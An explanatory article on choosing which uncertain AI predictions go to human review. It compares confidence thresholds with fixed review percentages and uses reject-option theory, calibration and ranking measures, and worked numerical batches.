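# Thresholds and fixed percentages for choosing which uncertain AI predictions people review

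## The two rules and the mistakes each can make

AI systems produce far more labels, grades and answers than people can check, so organisations that want human checking review some outputs and release the rest. Two rules for choosing which outputs to review are common. The threshold rule flags every output whose uncertainty passes a set cut-off, however many there are. The fixed-percentage rule flags a set share of each batch, starting with the most uncertain. The choice of rule affects both how many errors get through and how much work reviewers get. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, treats the share of output that still needs human inspection as the commercially relevant figure, ahead of accuracy.

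Suppose a model sorts 1,000 documents into categories and the staff have time to read 100 of them. Eighty of the labels are wrong, but the staff don't know how many are. If they read 100 documents at random, they will find about eight of the errors. To do better, they need some indication of how likely each label is to be wrong.

### Uncertainty scores

An uncertainty score is a number that should be higher when an output is more likely to be wrong. A confidence score is the same thing reversed (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*).

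Many classifiers already compute a probability for each possible label, so an uncertainty score can come directly from those probabilities. *PairAudit* (2026), a study of how to direct human review, subtracts the highest probability from one, so a document whose top label has a probability of 0.9 gets an uncertainty score of 0.1. With a language model, users can ask it to state its confidence as a number, ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers disagree, or use a second model as a critic. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one model labeled images and text, and then a model, often a different one, estimated the probability that each label was wrong.

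A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so agreement between its repeated answers does not guarantee correctness. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) gives this as the reason some researchers compare answers from different models instead. Agreement is also a coarse measure. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven language models grade each student answer five times. All five verdicts agreed in 89.5% of cases, four agreed in 6.1%, and only three agreed in 4.5%. A threshold rule that uses this score can send about 4.5%, about 10.6% or all of the grades to review, but no share in between.

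### The rules stated exactly

The threshold rule flags an output if its uncertainty score is above a cut-off *t* chosen before the outputs arrive. *Balancing Cost and Quality* (2022) applies the rule to scoring short exam answers. The system keeps its own score when its confidence is at or above a preset value, and trained graders rescore the rest.

Under the fixed-percentage rule, someone chooses a review share *b*, the fraction of all outputs that people will check. The rule sorts a batch of *N* outputs by uncertainty score and flags the top *b* × *N*, rounded to a whole number. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) defines the rule this way and selects at random among outputs tied for the last places.

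With a threshold, the review workload can change from batch to batch, while with a fixed percentage, the cut-off can change. If 100 of the 1,000 documents in a batch score above 0.3, a cut-off of 0.3 and a review share of 10% flag the same 100. If the next 1,000 documents are poor scans and 260 of them score above 0.3, the threshold rule flags all 260, which is more than the staff can read. The fixed-percentage rule still flags 100, as it would for any batch of 1,000, but its implied cut-off rises, perhaps to 0.45. A document scoring 0.4 would then go out unchecked, although it would have been reviewed in the first batch.

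How much the workload varies depends on how the scores are spread. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, observed that most candidate pairs in their record-matching software scored near 0 or near 1, leaving few in the uncertain middle. The Alan Turing Institute's practical guide *Confidence Thresholding* warns that a badly chosen cut-off can overwhelm reviewers or leave doubtful cases unreviewed, and that a cut-off can become unsuitable as data and models change.

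The rules also differ in when a system can apply them. It can apply a threshold to each output as it arrives. In the guide's fraud detection example, the system clears a transaction at once if its confidence is above 90% and sends it to an analyst if its confidence is below 70%. To apply a fixed percentage, the system has to wait for a batch or compare the transaction with a reference population. Texas school tests used a reference population in spring 2024. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024), the scoring engine sent a response to human scorers if its confidence fell below the 10th percentile, and the contractor had calculated the percentiles beforehand from a held-out sample of responses that people had scored. Although the cut-off came from a percentage of that sample, it stayed fixed, so it worked as a threshold and the share of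 new responses below it could drift away from 10%.

Lin and colleagues describe a selection method called "thresholding" that is in effect a fixed-percentage rule, because it sets the threshold so that the flagged cases fit a given budget. A percentage setting may also have nothing to do with uncertainty. The documentation of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a condition named "Sampling" that sends a chosen percentage of forms to people regardless of confidence. This random sample is useful for auditing a model but doesn't replace checking its most uncertain outputs.

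### False alarms and misses

Under either rule, each document is flagged or unflagged, and its label is correct or wrong. Suppose a rule flags 100 documents and 50 of them have wrong labels.

| | Label wrong | Label correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 50 (caught) | 50 (false alarms) | 100 |
| **Not flagged** | 30 (misses) | 870 (rightly released) | 900 |
| **Total** | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

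A false alarm is a correct output that the rule flags, which takes up a reviewer's time. A miss is a wrong output that the rule does not flag, so it reaches whoever relies on the result. The error rate is the fraction of all outputs that are wrong, here 80 in 1,000, or 8%.

Two further fractions describe how well the rule has done. The catch rate is the fraction of all wrong outputs that the rule flags: 50 of 80, or 62.5%. The queue yield is the fraction of flagged outputs that are wrong: 50 of 100, or 50%. Statisticians call these recall and precision. The catch rate matters most to the people who depend on the labels, while the queue yield describes what a reviewer meets during a day's work. One equation ties them together:

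queue yield = catch rate × error rate ÷ review share

In the example that is 0.625 × 0.08 ÷ 0.10 = 0.5. Gulati and Wunder prove a companion identity for the outputs that nobody reviews:

error rate among unflagged outputs = error rate × (1 − catch rate) ÷ (1 − review share)

This gives 0.08 × 0.375 ÷ 0.9, or 3.3%, which matches the 30 misses among 900 unflagged documents. For a given error rate and review share, the catch rate determines the other two figures. If a vendor reports both a higher catch rate and fewer errors among released outputs, for the same data and review share, both figures describe the same improvement.

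The fixed-percentage rule makes some mistakes unavoidable. With 80 wrong labels and 100 places in the queue, at least 20 flagged documents must be false alarms, even if the uncertainty score is perfect. With 150 wrong labels, the rule must miss at least 50. With a perfect score and a well-placed cut-off, the threshold rule could flag every wrong label and nothing else, whether there were 80 or 150. However, it may flag more documents than the staff have time to read.

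Names for the four cells vary, which can reverse the meaning of a report. Here "positive" would mean flagged, so a miss would be a false negative. The software company super.AI uses the opposite convention in its help page *Setting custom confidence score thresholds*, where a "false positive" is a wrong output that the system accepted and a "false negative" is a correct output that it sent to review. Researchers have long used both conventions. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) gives its results once with correct outputs as the positive class and once with errors. Muric and Minton instead apply the terms to the category that the classifier assigns, so a false positive is a pair of records that the software wrongly declares a match.

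"Above the threshold" is ambiguous in the same way. *Balancing Cost and Quality* sets its threshold on confidence, so answers above it skip review. Lin and colleagues set theirs on the estimated probability of error, so labels above it go to review.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It is calibrated if it matches how often outputs are correct, so that 75% of outputs given 75% confidence are correct. It ranks well if wrong outputs tend to get lower confidence than correct ones, whatever the actual values are. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

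In a set of five labels, three are correct and two are wrong. Score A gives all five a confidence of 60%. It is perfectly calibrated, because three in five are correct, but it is useless for choosing between them. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same constant score to make this point. Score B gives the three correct labels 99% and the two wrong ones 98%. It ranks the labels perfectly but is badly calibrated, because both labels it rates at 98% are wrong.

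A fixed-percentage rule that flags two labels in five catches both errors with score B, but picks two labels at random with score A. A threshold rule that flags every label below 90% confidence sends all five to review with score A and none with score B, so it misses both errors with score B. The fixed-percentage rule uses only the order of the scores, so, as Gulati and Wunder note, rescaling the scores doesn't change which labels it flags as long as the order stays the same. A threshold rule could also work with score B, but only if someone knew to set the cut-off between 98% and 99%. A cut-off chosen because 90% sounds safe depends on the scores being calibrated.

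Both kinds of score occur in practice. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested detectors for a rare type of error in open-weight language models and found an average gap of less than two percentage points between predicted and actual rates, but AUROC values of only 0.47 to 0.66. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite. They had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, then try to settle them. Across the 87 problems in the main analysis, its average forecast was 61.7% and its success rate was 10.3%, yet the AUROC was 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the AUROC is a rough estimate, but the model was clearly overconfident.

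The best-calibrated source of confidence scores may not be the best at ranking predictions. Among the larger models that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested, stated confidence was the best calibrated of three sources on all three sets of student answers, but the probability of the model's "yes" or "no" ranked the grades slightly better on two of them. Both sources gave mostly high scores, with 86% above 0.8, so a cut-off at the midpoint of the scale would have flagged very few grades for review.

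The same confidence score can also mean different things from different models. On a chart-reading quiz in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro stated almost the same average confidence, 97.9 and 97.8 out of 100, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Pro 84.3%. An office that swapped one for the other and kept its cut-off would probably notice no change in the number of predictions sent for review, despite the difference in accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of stated confidence, found that newer models are not always better calibrated.

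Ranking is the harder of the two properties to repair. With enough checked examples, an analyst can rescale score B to make its numbers right, but rescaling score A can't separate labels that have the same score. Yona and colleagues report that published AUROC values for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%, cutting the error rate among released answers to 5% required holding back 52% of the correct answers, which would all be false alarms in a review queue.

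### Why the true error rate is usually unknown

The two-by-two table above is complete only because the example supplied the correct labels. In practice, the office would see only the top row. After reading the 100 flagged documents, the staff know that 50 labels were wrong, which gives them the queue yield. They don't know how many of the other 900 labels are wrong. There could be no misses, 30 or 300, and without that number nobody can calculate the error rate or the catch rate. The queue yield can't be used as an estimate of the error rate either, because the rule picked those documents for looking doubtful.

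Released outputs aren't checked in the ordinary course of work, so finding the wrong ones takes deliberate effort. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 of the 14,274 medical claims that an automatic verifier had accepted and found five wrong. After adjusting for how the sample was drawn, the study estimated that 3.2% of the accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. That interval corresponds to between 95 and 963 wrong claims.

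## Which outputs to review when error probabilities are known

An office that knew the exact probability of error for every label could work out which labels to review, even though it would not know which ones were wrong. For example, if the labels on ten documents have a 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 7%, 8%, 15%, 20%, 40% and 50% chance of being wrong, an average of 1.5 of them will be wrong. The mathematics for choosing which labels to review comes from research on classifiers with a reject option, which can decline to answer and pass a case to a person. In that research, rejecting an output means flagging it for review.

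### Three versions of the problem

Coverage is the fraction of outputs that the system releases without review, so it equals one minus the review share. Selective risk is the average loss among the released outputs. If every error counts as a loss of 1, selective risk is the error rate among unflagged outputs. Write p(x) for the probability that output x is wrong, and a(x) for the probability that the rule releases it, which is usually 1 or 0. With E standing for the average over all outputs,

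coverage = E[a(x)]

selective risk = E[a(x) × p(x)] ÷ E[a(x)]

If the office releases the six safest labels in the example, coverage is 60% and selective risk is 0.25 ÷ 6, or 4.2%. When some errors are worse than others, p(x) is replaced by the expected loss from releasing x, which Franc and colleagues call the conditional risk.

They set out three problems that differ in what the office must specify. In the price problem, the office sets a price for each review and minimizes the total cost of errors and reviews. In the risk-target problem, it sets the highest selective risk it will accept and releases as many outputs as it can within that limit. In the share problem, it sets a minimum coverage and minimizes selective risk.

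The price problem goes back to Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*. Chow worked at Burroughs, an office-machine company, on devices that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques. Such a device could reject a smudged character instead of guessing. Chow gave every kind of misreading its own cost, because reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine, and looked for the rule with the lowest expected cost. A second paper by Chow, from 1970, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, uses one cost for all errors, one for all rejections and one for all correct readings. It combines them into a single number:

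t = (cost of rejection − cost of a correct reading) ÷ (cost of an error − cost of a correct reading)

Chow's rule rejects a character if the probability of its most likely reading is below 1 − *t*. If an error has a loss of 1 and a correct reading has a loss of 0, *t* is the loss from a review. Each output can then be decided separately, by comparing *t* with p(x), the output's probability of error, which is also the expected loss from releasing it. When *t* is 0.12, the office in the example reviews the four labels that are more than 12% likely to be wrong.

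In *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, Pietraszek (2005) found in simulations that the number of cases sent to review depended heavily on the costs entered, which many users would have to guess. Pietraszek therefore proposed two versions that don't require a cost for each review. One caps the share of cases reviewed at what people can handle. For example, if 300 cases arrive each hour and staff can review 30, the cap is 10%. The other limits the cost of errors among the classified cases and minimises the number of reviews, which might suit a medical test with a required level of reliability.

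Chow solved a form of the share problem in 1957 by finding the rule with the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate, but Franc and colleagues credit Pietraszek with both the share problem and the risk-target problem. Chow divided the errors by all characters and Pietraszek divided them by the classified cases only, but the two measures rank rules in the same order when the share is fixed. Pietraszek's method covers yes/no classifiers built in one particular way, while Franc and colleagues allow any number of categories and any loss.

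| Problem | What the office specifies | Result for the ten documents |
|---|---|---|
| Price | A review costs 0.12 errors | Review the four riskiest labels |
| Risk target | At most 5% errors among released labels | Review the three riskiest labels, and the fourth half the time |
| Share | Review 40% | Review the four riskiest labels |

In the price problem, the number the office specifies is also the cut-off. In the other two problems, the cut-off depends on the error probabilities of the whole batch. With a risk target, the office releases labels from the safest upwards until their average risk reaches the target. Six labels average 4.2% and seven average 5.7%, so a 5% target is reached partway through the seventh label. That label has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the cut-off is 15%, three times the target. If the office instead used the target as the cut-off and reviewed everything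 above 5%, it would check six labels and release four, with an average risk of 2.5%. It would meet its target but do at least two unnecessary reviews.

### Why the best rule is a cut-off

Franc and colleagues prove that a rule of the same form solves all three problems. The rule releases outputs whose conditional risk is below a cut-off, flags those above it, and randomly releases or flags those exactly at it. The core of the proof is an exchange argument.

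A rule might release output *i* and flag output *j* for review even though *i* is more likely to be wrong. Reviewing *i* and releasing *j* instead would lower the expected number of errors among released outputs by p(i) − p(j), with the same number of reviews. In the example, a rule that flags the 8% label and releases the 15% label leaves 0.32 expected errors among six released labels. Swapping the two reduces this to 0.25.

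The swap helps in each problem:

- With a price, the cost of reviews is unchanged and the cost of errors falls.
- With a fixed share, coverage is unchanged and selective risk falls.
- With a risk target, selective risk falls at the same coverage, which may leave room to release another output.

Swaps can continue as long as a released output is riskier than a flagged one. After the last swap, every flagged output is at least as risky as every released one, which is what a cut-off produces. The full proof also covers rules that release an output with some probability between 0 and 1. For these rules, each swap moves a little of the release probability from the riskier output to the safer one.

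The argument determines the order in which to review outputs, while the price, target or share determines how many to review. The argument doesn't determine which label the system should propose. Franc and colleagues show that in all three problems the system can propose the label with the lowest expected loss, as it would if review were impossible. An office can therefore choose its classifier first and its review rule afterwards.

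They call an uncertainty score proper if it ranks outputs in the same order as their conditional risk, and they show that a proper score is enough to build the best rule. An office that has set a price on review would still need checked examples to find the score that corresponds to that price.

This result means the threshold rule and the fixed-percentage rule are equivalent for a single known batch, because for any review share, some cut-off flags the same outputs, apart from ties.

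### Ties at the cut-off

In the price problem, ties don't matter, because an output exactly at the cut-off costs the same on average whether the office reviews it or releases it. In the other two problems, a large group of tied outputs can make it impossible to meet the target or share exactly.

Chow's 1970 paper gives an example with two categories of pattern. Three-eighths of cases are ambiguous, and in each of them the better guess has a one-third chance of being wrong. The remaining cases are certain. A plain cut-off can either reject all of the ambiguous cases and make no errors, or reject none and make errors in one-eighth of all cases. To reject 15% of all cases, the system has to pick two-fifths of the ambiguous ones at random, which leaves an error rate of 7.5%.

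Language models that state their confidence in round numbers can produce the same situation. Suppose a model labels 1,000 documents and gives 600 labels a confidence of 95%, 250 a confidence of 90% and 150 a confidence of 80%, and that these values are calibrated. If an office has time for 200 reviews, a cut-off alone flags either too few labels (150) or too many (400). The office can instead review all 150 labels at 80% and 50 of the 250 at 90%, chosen at random. The reviewers would then find about 35 errors, 30 in the first group and 5 in the second.

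If all 250 tied labels had the same chance of being wrong, any choice of 50 would find the same number of errors on average. That is rarely certain, because a model may assign 90% confidence to both clean typed letters and faded handwritten ones. If the software takes the first 50 in a file sorted by date or customer, the same kinds of document could go unreviewed every time. A random draw gives each tied document the same chance of review and finds errors at the group's average rate. A second score that separates the tied labels would find more errors if it ranked them well.

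### What the price of a review includes

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, works out when a review is worth its cost and allows for mistakes by the reviewer. Let *q* be the probability that a field is correct, *L* the loss from an error, *c* the cost of a review, and *r* the probability that the field is still wrong after review. Releasing the field costs (1 − q)L on average, and reviewing it costs c + rL. Review is cheaper when

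c + rL < (1 − q)L

Dividing by *L* and rearranging gives

q < 1 − r − c/L

With L = 100, c = 5 and r = 0.05, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.90, so the office should review any field that is less than 90% likely to be correct. Reviewing a field has an expected loss of 10, compared with 15 for releasing a field at 85% and 5 for releasing one at 95%. In the terms of Chow's rule, a review counts as 0.10 errors, half from the reviewer's time and half from the errors that remain after review.

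The cut-off rises with the loss. If an error in a payment amount costs 1,000, the office should review amounts with confidence below 94.5%. If an error in an item description costs 10, the cut-off is 45%. If an error costs only 5, the right-hand side is negative, and review costs more than it saves even for a field that is certainly wrong. Lonkar concludes that one confidence cut-off is not generally best for fields with different losses, review costs and reviewers.

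The same point applies to reviewing a fixed percentage of outputs, which are usually ranked only by their chance of error. With the same reviewer, and before subtracting the cost of review, checking an amount that is 8% likely to be wrong gains (0.08 − 0.05) × 1,000, or 30, while checking a description that is 40% likely to be wrong gains 3.5. The reviewer should therefore check the amount first, even though it is only one-fifth as likely to be wrong.

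The formula treats *r* as a constant, which is doubtful. A scan that is too smudged for the software to read may also be too smudged for a person. Suppose review would lower one field's chance of being wrong from 50% to 45% and another's from 30% to 2%. Reviewing the second removes more than five times as much risk, but a rule based on the software's uncertainty would pick the first. The exchange argument still works if the office instead ranks fields by how much risk a review removes. Lonkar notes that a practical model may also have to allow for differences in reviewers' skill, delays in the queue and errors that reviewers introduce.

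An office can also put a price on reviews and limit the staff time spent on them. Lonkar describes a rule that minimises the total cost of errors and reviews, subject to a maximum review share and separate error limits for critical facts such as amounts and account numbers. If no cut-off meets all the limits, the system does not qualify to run unattended. When the staff limit prevents some reviews that would be worth their cost, the cut-off shifts as it would if each review cost more.

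### The price implied by a fixed percentage

An office that fixes the percentage of labels to review also implies a cost per review, usually without calculating it. With L = 100 and r = 0.05, reviewing a label that has a chance *p* of being wrong is worth 100 × (p − 0.05). In the ten-document example, if the office reviews 40% of the labels, the last one reviewed has a 15% chance of being wrong, so reviewing it is worth 10. The next label has an 8% chance, so reviewing it would be worth 3. Choosing 40% therefore implies that a review costs between 3 and 10, which is consistent with the actual cost of 5.

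Other shares fit less well. With a 20% share, the office doesn't review the label with a 20% chance of error, though that review would be worth 15 and cost only 5. With a 60% share, it also reviews the label with a 7% chance of error, spending 5 to save 2. If the next batch is harder, reviewing the last flagged output will be worth more, so the implied price will rise even if the share stays the same.

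In a large batch, the gap between the last flagged output and the first unflagged one is usually tiny, so the implied price is almost exact. Chow's 1970 paper expresses it as a slope. If *E* is the number of errors released as a fraction of all outputs, and *R* is the review share, then at cut-off *t*

dE/dR = −t

Outputs at the cut-off have a chance *t* of being wrong, so each of the next few reviews removes about *t* errors on average. At a cut-off of 0.15, a small increase in the review share removes about 15 errors per 100 extra reviews. As the share grows, the cut-off falls and each extra review removes fewer errors. Chow observed that this matched practical experience, in which removing the last errors generally meant rejecting too many outputs.

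A risk target also implies how many errors one review is worth. Franc and Prusa's *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* derives an explicit relation between the target and this value. In the ten-document example, the 5% target puts the cut-off at the 15% label, so it treats one review as worth 0.15 errors if the reviewer is perfect. A manager who finds that value absurd has a reason to reconsider the target.

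### Two cut-offs for yes/no decisions

Many classifiers answer a yes/no question, such as whether two records describe the same person, and give a probability *s* that the answer is yes. If the system picks the likelier answer, its chance of being wrong is the smaller of *s* and 1 − *s*. A single cut-off on the chance of error therefore gives two cut-offs on *s*. If preventing 0.12 errors on average is just enough to justify a review, people review cases with *s* between 0.12 and 0.88, and the system decides the rest.

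Muric and Minton use this to show that, with calibrated probabilities and perfect reviewers, an office gets the most correct decisions from a fixed number of reviews by reviewing the cases with probabilities closest to 0.5. This holds for any distribution of scores. However, the main objective in their simulations is the expected number of true matches, which a system can maximise by declaring every pair a match. They mention the total number of correct decisions as an alternative, and it is a better guide to where reviews help.

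The review zone is not centred on 0.5 when the two kinds of error have different costs. Suppose that allowing a fraudulent payment costs 100, blocking a good one costs 20, and a review costs 5 and is always right. If the probability of fraud is *s*, allowing the payment costs 100*s* on average and blocking it costs 20(1 − *s*). Review is cheaper than allowing when *s* is above 0.05, and cheaper than blocking when *s* is below 0.75. Review is most valuable at *s* = 1/6, where allowing and blocking both cost 16.7. A fixed-percentage rule should therefore rank cases by the expected cost of the better automatic decision and review the highest first.

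A review that costs more than 16.7 is never worthwhile. This limit follows from a general condition that Pietraszek derived, under which a review can cost no more than the product of the two error costs divided by their sum. When both errors cost the same, the limit is half the cost of an error, because a system that picks the likelier of two answers is never more than 50% likely to be wrong.

Some offices judge their systems by a measure that isn't an average of separate losses, such as F1, and the equivalence result doesn't apply to these measures. F1 combines precision (the fraction of predicted matches that are real) and recall (the fraction of real matches that the system finds). Muric and Minton point out that the best single cut-off for F1 is half the F1 score it achieves, so a system with a best F1 of 0.8 should declare a match when the probability is above 0.4. The most useful predictions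 to review may therefore not be centred on 0.5. *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift* (2018) reports that, in simulated data with nine negative cases for each positive one, the best 30% of cases to withhold differed sharply depending on the measure.

A single figure for the share of cases reviewed can also hide an uneven burden. In medical screening, most of those cases could be healthy people called back for another look. *MOBA* (Guan, 2019) sets one limit on the share of positive cases that the system sends to review and another on the share of negative cases, then searches for the pairs of cut-offs that best reduce both error rates. This avoids having to assign a numerical penalty to a missed cancer. However, the method has to choose its cut-offs using cases whose true category is already known, so the limits may not hold exactly for later patients.

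### When scores put outputs in the wrong order

The exchange argument relies on true error probabilities. An office that has only a model's confidence scores can make a swap that looks helpful but releases the riskier output. A cut-off on a poor score is still easy to apply, but the proof no longer shows it is the best rule.

One sign of trouble is an error rate that rises as the cut-off gets stricter. With a proper score, this can't happen. A stricter cut-off removes the riskiest of the released outputs, so the average risk of the rest falls or stays the same. Lonkar points out that without such an assumption only coverage has to fall. Suppose software reads 1,000 fields with these results:

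| Confidence | Fields | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 95% | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| 80% | 500 | 50 | 10% |

If the office releases every field unchecked, 6.8% of released fields are wrong. Releasing only fields at 95% confidence or above lowers that rate to 3.6%, but raising the cutoff to 99% increases it to 10%. This could happen if the software misreads one supplier's invoice layout with complete confidence. The number of released errors still falls, from 68 to 18 to 10, because reviewing more fields can't add errors as long as reviewers don't introduce any. But the office would do 400 extra reviews to catch eight errors, and the fields it still released would have a higher error rate than before. Once it knows the true error rate at each confidence level, it can do better by reviewing the 99% group before the 95% group.

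Scores can also order predictions correctly within each category but not across categories. Suppose that labels with a stated confidence of 90% are correct 96% of the time on typed forms and 80% of the time on handwritten ones. A single cut-off at 85% would release both, and a fixed percentage would treat them as equally doubtful, although the handwritten labels are five times as likely to be wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate cut-off for each category of data. A stricter cut-off for handwriting would send the handwritten labels to review first. But each extra cut-off needs its own checked examples, and a rare category may have few.

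If the estimated probabilities are wrong, an office can misjudge its error rate as well as its review order. Chow's 1970 paper shows that, under the best rule, an office can calculate the errors among its released outputs from how the review share changes with the cut-off. This amounts to adding up the error probabilities of the released outputs, which gives 0.25 expected errors for the six safest labels in the ten-document example. Chow recommended the calculation because finding actual errors required costly human inspection. But the estimate would be too low with an overconfident model, such as the one that Khaitan and colleagues tested on geometry conjectures.

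## A worked calculation of both rules as the error rate changes

For a single known batch, some threshold flags the same outputs as any given fixed percentage. The two rules flag different outputs when the next batch is different. Its documents may be harder or easier to label, or the model's confidence scores may have shifted while its accuracy stayed the same. Arithmetic shows what each rule does in these cases, and part of it holds for any model and any scores.

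### How many errors a review share can catch

Multiplying both sides of the equation for queue yield by the review share gives two expressions for the fraction of all outputs that are both wrong and flagged:

catch rate × error rate = queue yield × review share

Neither the catch rate nor the queue yield can exceed 1. Setting the queue yield to 1 gives a ceiling on the catch rate, and setting the catch rate to 1 gives a ceiling on the queue yield:

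catch rate ≤ review share ÷ error rate

queue yield ≤ error rate ÷ review share

If an office reviews 10% of its outputs and 20% of all outputs are wrong, it can catch at most half the errors, however good its scores are. If 2% are wrong, it could catch them all, but at least 80% of the outputs it reviews would be correct.

| Error rate | Highest possible catch rate at a 10% review share | Highest possible queue yield at a 10% review share |
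|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 20% |
| 5% | 100% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 40% | 25% | 100% |

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) held the share of answers reviewed at 20% and varied the wrong-answer rate from 5% to 30%. It compared ranking answers by their risk of being wrong with ranking them by how much a review would help. At a 5% rate, the review queue had four places for every wrong answer, and the two rankings left almost the same exposure to wrong answers (0.155 and 0.156 on the paper's measure). From 10% upwards, ranking by how much a review would help left less exposure. At 30%, reviewing 20% of answers could catch at most two-thirds of the wrong ones under any ranking.

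The ceiling on queue yield matters to an office that wants to protect its reviewers from false alarms. *Partial VOROS* (2025) compares yes/no classifiers under a capacity limit and a minimum precision, which an organisation would set by asking staff how many false alarms they can tolerate. Its main example is hospital early-warning alerts. If an office wants at least 30% of the outputs in its queue to be wrong, and 4.8% of all outputs are wrong, it can review at most 16% of all outputs. If the error rate falls to 2%, that limit falls to 6.7%. The yield from a fixed review share of 10% would then fall below the office's minimum, even with perfect scores.

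### Six batches

Suppose a model produces labels in batches of 1,000 and gives each label a confidence of 0.98, 0.75 or 0.50. These scores are calibrated, so 2%, 25% and 50% of the labels at each score, respectively, are wrong. The threshold rule flags every label with confidence below 0.80. The fixed-percentage rule flags the least confident 10% of each batch and picks at random among ties. Reviewers find every error in the labels they check.

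| Batch | What is different | Labels at each confidence | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary batch | 900 at 0.98, 80 at 0.75, 20 at 0.50 | 48 |
| B | Harder inputs | 500 at 0.98, 300 at 0.75, 200 at 0.50 | 185 |
| C | Easier inputs | 950 at 0.98, 40 at 0.75, 10 at 0.50 | 34 |
| D | Batch A with every score lowered by 0.20 | 900 at 0.78, 80 at 0.55, 20 at 0.30 | 48 |
| E | Batch A with every score raised | 900 at 0.99, 80 at 0.90, 20 at 0.85 | 48 |
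| F | Batch A with 10% errors in the top band | 900 at 0.98, 80 at 0.75, 20 at 0.50 | 120 |

The expected number of errors in batch A is 900 × 0.02 + 80 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.50 = 18 + 20 + 10 = 48. If errors occur independently, a real batch of this kind would usually have between 36 and 60.

The threshold rule flags a different number of labels in almost every batch, while the fixed-percentage rule always flags 100:

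| Batch | Threshold: flagged | Threshold: caught | Threshold: false alarms | Threshold: misses | Percentage: caught | Percentage: false alarms | Percentage: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 70 | 18 | 30 | 70 | 18 |
| B | 500 | 175 | 325 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 135 |
| C | 50 | 15 | 35 | 19 | 16 | 84 | 18 |
| D | 1,000 | 48 | 952 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 18 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 30 | 70 | 18 |
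| F | 100 | 30 | 70 | 90 | 30 | 70 | 90 |

### Harder and easier inputs

On the harder batch B, the threshold rule sends five times as many labels to review as on batch A. It misses only 10 errors, and the error rate among released labels stays at 2%. The fixed-percentage rule can send only half of the 200 labels at 0.50 to review. It misses 135 errors, and 15% of the labels it releases are wrong.

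The reviewers would have little reason to suspect this. The share of errors in their queue rises from 30% to 50%, so they find more errors per hour than usual, while the unchecked labels get much worse. The limit on reviews explains part of the damage, since 100 reviews can catch at most 54% of 185 errors. The actual catch rate is 27% because half the flagged labels are correct.

On the easier batch C, the fixed-percentage rule fills its queue with 50 labels at 0.98, which contain one error in total. The threshold rule skips those reviews. The two kinds of mismatch are very unequal in this example. The fixed-percentage rule wastes 50 reviews on the easy batch, but on the hard one it lets through 125 more errors than the threshold rule.

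A single measure of ranking quality would not have predicted the trouble with batch B. The scores in B have an AUROC of 0.82, better than the 0.78 in batch A, yet a 10% review share catches 27% of the errors in B and 62.5% in A. Gulati and Wunder prove an identity that accounts for this:

average catch rate over all review shares = error rate ÷ 2 + (1 − error rate) × AUROC

For batch A the right-hand side is 0.024 + 0.952 × 0.780, or 0.767. That average gives a review share of 80% the same weight as one of 5%, though few offices could review 80% of their predictions. Two scores with the same AUROC can therefore lead reviewers to quite different numbers of errors at the share an office uses.

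In an experiment on questions about videos, a threshold accepted fewer answers when the inputs were harder. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 questions with up to 18 frames from each video, then the same questions with only 6 frames. The same threshold accepted 63.7% of the answers with up to 18 frames and 53.7% with 6. About 9% of the accepted answers were wrong in each case.

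After the model lost about two-thirds of its visual evidence, more answers went to people and the released ones were no worse. That is close to what an office that reviews everything below the cut-off would want. Ortiz reads the experiment as a warning because the model's median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, which is a fair criticism of the scores. The experiment covered only one model and one set of questions, and a different cut-off might not have worked as well.

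Even with calibrated scores, a threshold does not always keep the error rate among released labels steady. It limits the risk of error for each released label, but the average also depends on how many labels score just above it. The rate stays steady in batch B because every released label has the same confidence. If the threshold were 0.70, the office would also release the labels at 0.75, and the error rate would be 3.9% (38 in 980) in batch A and 10.6% (85 in 800) in batch B.

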